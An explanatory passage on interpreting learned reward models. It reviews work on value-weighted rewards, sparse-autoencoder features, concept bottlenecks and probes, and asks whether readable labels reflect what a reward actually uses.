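
A learned reward is harder to read than a stated goal, but researchers have tried building rewards from named parts. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. A network first learns a separate reward for each named value, such as comfort, from comparisons based only on that value. The method then fits one weight per value to an agent's behaviour, so people can read from the weights what the agent is supposed to care about.

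They tested this on simulated agents. For firefighters who balanced professional practice against saving lives at all costs, the learned weights were almost exactly right. For drivers on a map of Shanghai roads, they sometimes weren't. These are the weights for one driver:

| | Sustainability | Comfort | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| True weights | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Learned weights | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

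The learned reward still predicted 95% of this driver's preferences between random pairs of routes. But anyone who read the weights would think that the driver cared about fuel, and that comfort mattered nearly as much as speed. Roads that save fuel also tend to save time, so we can't work out the weights from the driver's routes, just as we couldn't tell from red crosses whether the maze agent valued colour or shape.

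Even correct weights are easy to misread, because they depend on the units. In the paper's running example, a driver gives efficiency twice the weight of sustainability. The city route scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. The weighted totals are −5.6 for the city route and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the slower highway despite apparently caring more about speed.

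The names can also be wrong. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to groups of simulated agents with different priorities. In a driving task, the learned model predicted 91% of the agents' overall preferences, but its reward for comfort agreed with only 75% of their comparisons of comfort.

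Language models provide many more possible features than a designer could name. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, extract them with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites an embedding as a combination of a few features from a long list. For their larger model, the list has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any answer. The reward is a weighted sum of the active features. GPT-4o labels the features based on the text that activates them.

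None of these readable models paid for its labels with lower overall accuracy than the method its developers compared it with:

| Test | Readable model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighters' preferences | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Drivers' preferences | 90.8% | 89.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 73.6 | 71.8 |

The first two comparisons are weak evidence of whether readability reduces performance, because the older method also learns one reward per value. The last comparison is with an ordinary reward model, Skywork-Llama-8B. Most of the readable model's lead over it comes from one of the benchmark's six categories, and the ordinary model did better on factual accuracy and safety. The pretrained features improved the readable model's score, which fell to 68.4 when Zhang and colleagues replaced them with a randomly initialised layer of the same size.

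### Does the label describe what the system uses?

One of these features has the label "ethical considerations" and a positive weight. It is active for advice never to ask for sensitive information by email, but also for "feel free to ask", a stock phrase that chatbots put at the end of answers. Someone who read only the label would think the model was rewarding ethics in both cases. A reader would also have to add up to 192 small contributions together to see why one answer scored higher than another.

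Zhang and colleagues tested a safety feature by increasing its weight. The scores of good answers to safety questions rose, and the scores of all other answers hardly changed. Any active feature affects the score by design, so the experiment mainly tests whether this feature is active in the right places. The result is encouraging but incomplete. The other answers included bad answers to safety questions and everything unrelated to safety, so a rise among the bad answers could have gone unnoticed in such a large group.

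A stricter design computes the whole reward from scores for a short list of named concepts. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten, including helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and safety, with labels from GPT-4o. But the model learns the scores partly from overall preferences, so a score called "helpfulness" can also reflect anything else that predicts which answer people prefer. The weights on the concepts also change with the prompt, so no single list of weights describes the objective.

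Laguna and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which concept labels to collect. The best one made the concept scores accurate much sooner, yet all the models predicted preferences about equally well. Accuracy on preferences is therefore a poor test of whether the concept scores match their names. The paper's main results do not include an ordinary reward model for comparison, so they do not show whether the bottleneck makes predictions less accurate.

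Researchers can also look for a concept in a network that wasn't designed to be readable. They train a *probe*, a small model, to predict the concept from the embedding. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the network may not use it. For example, the robot that stores d + t and d − t, where d is the mug's distance from the laptop and t is its tilt, could have a reward equal to their sum, 2d. A probe could still recover the tilt perfectly. The owner could see an accurate tilt reading and assume that the robot was trying not to spill, although tilting the mug has no effect on the reward. In TwoRoom, a milder case, a probe could read the dot's position almost exactly from an embedding whose distances made poor use of it.

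Looking for a correlation between tilt and reward wouldn't help her, because if the mug usually tilts when it is close to the laptop, the reward will be lower for tilted mugs even if tilt itself doesn't affect it. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because a neural reward can compute quantities that a linear probe can't, such as the distance between two objects.

A more reliable test is to change one thing and see whether the decision changes. The owner could tilt the mug without moving it closer to the laptop and check whether its score falls. If the robot uses named concepts, she can change a concept directly. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how an expert can correct a few wrong concepts while such a model is in use, which significantly improves its accuracy. If the robot has marked a full mug as empty,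 she can correct the label and ask for a new plan. If the plan stays the same even when the shortest route runs over the laptop, the label probably doesn't affect where the robot carries the mug.
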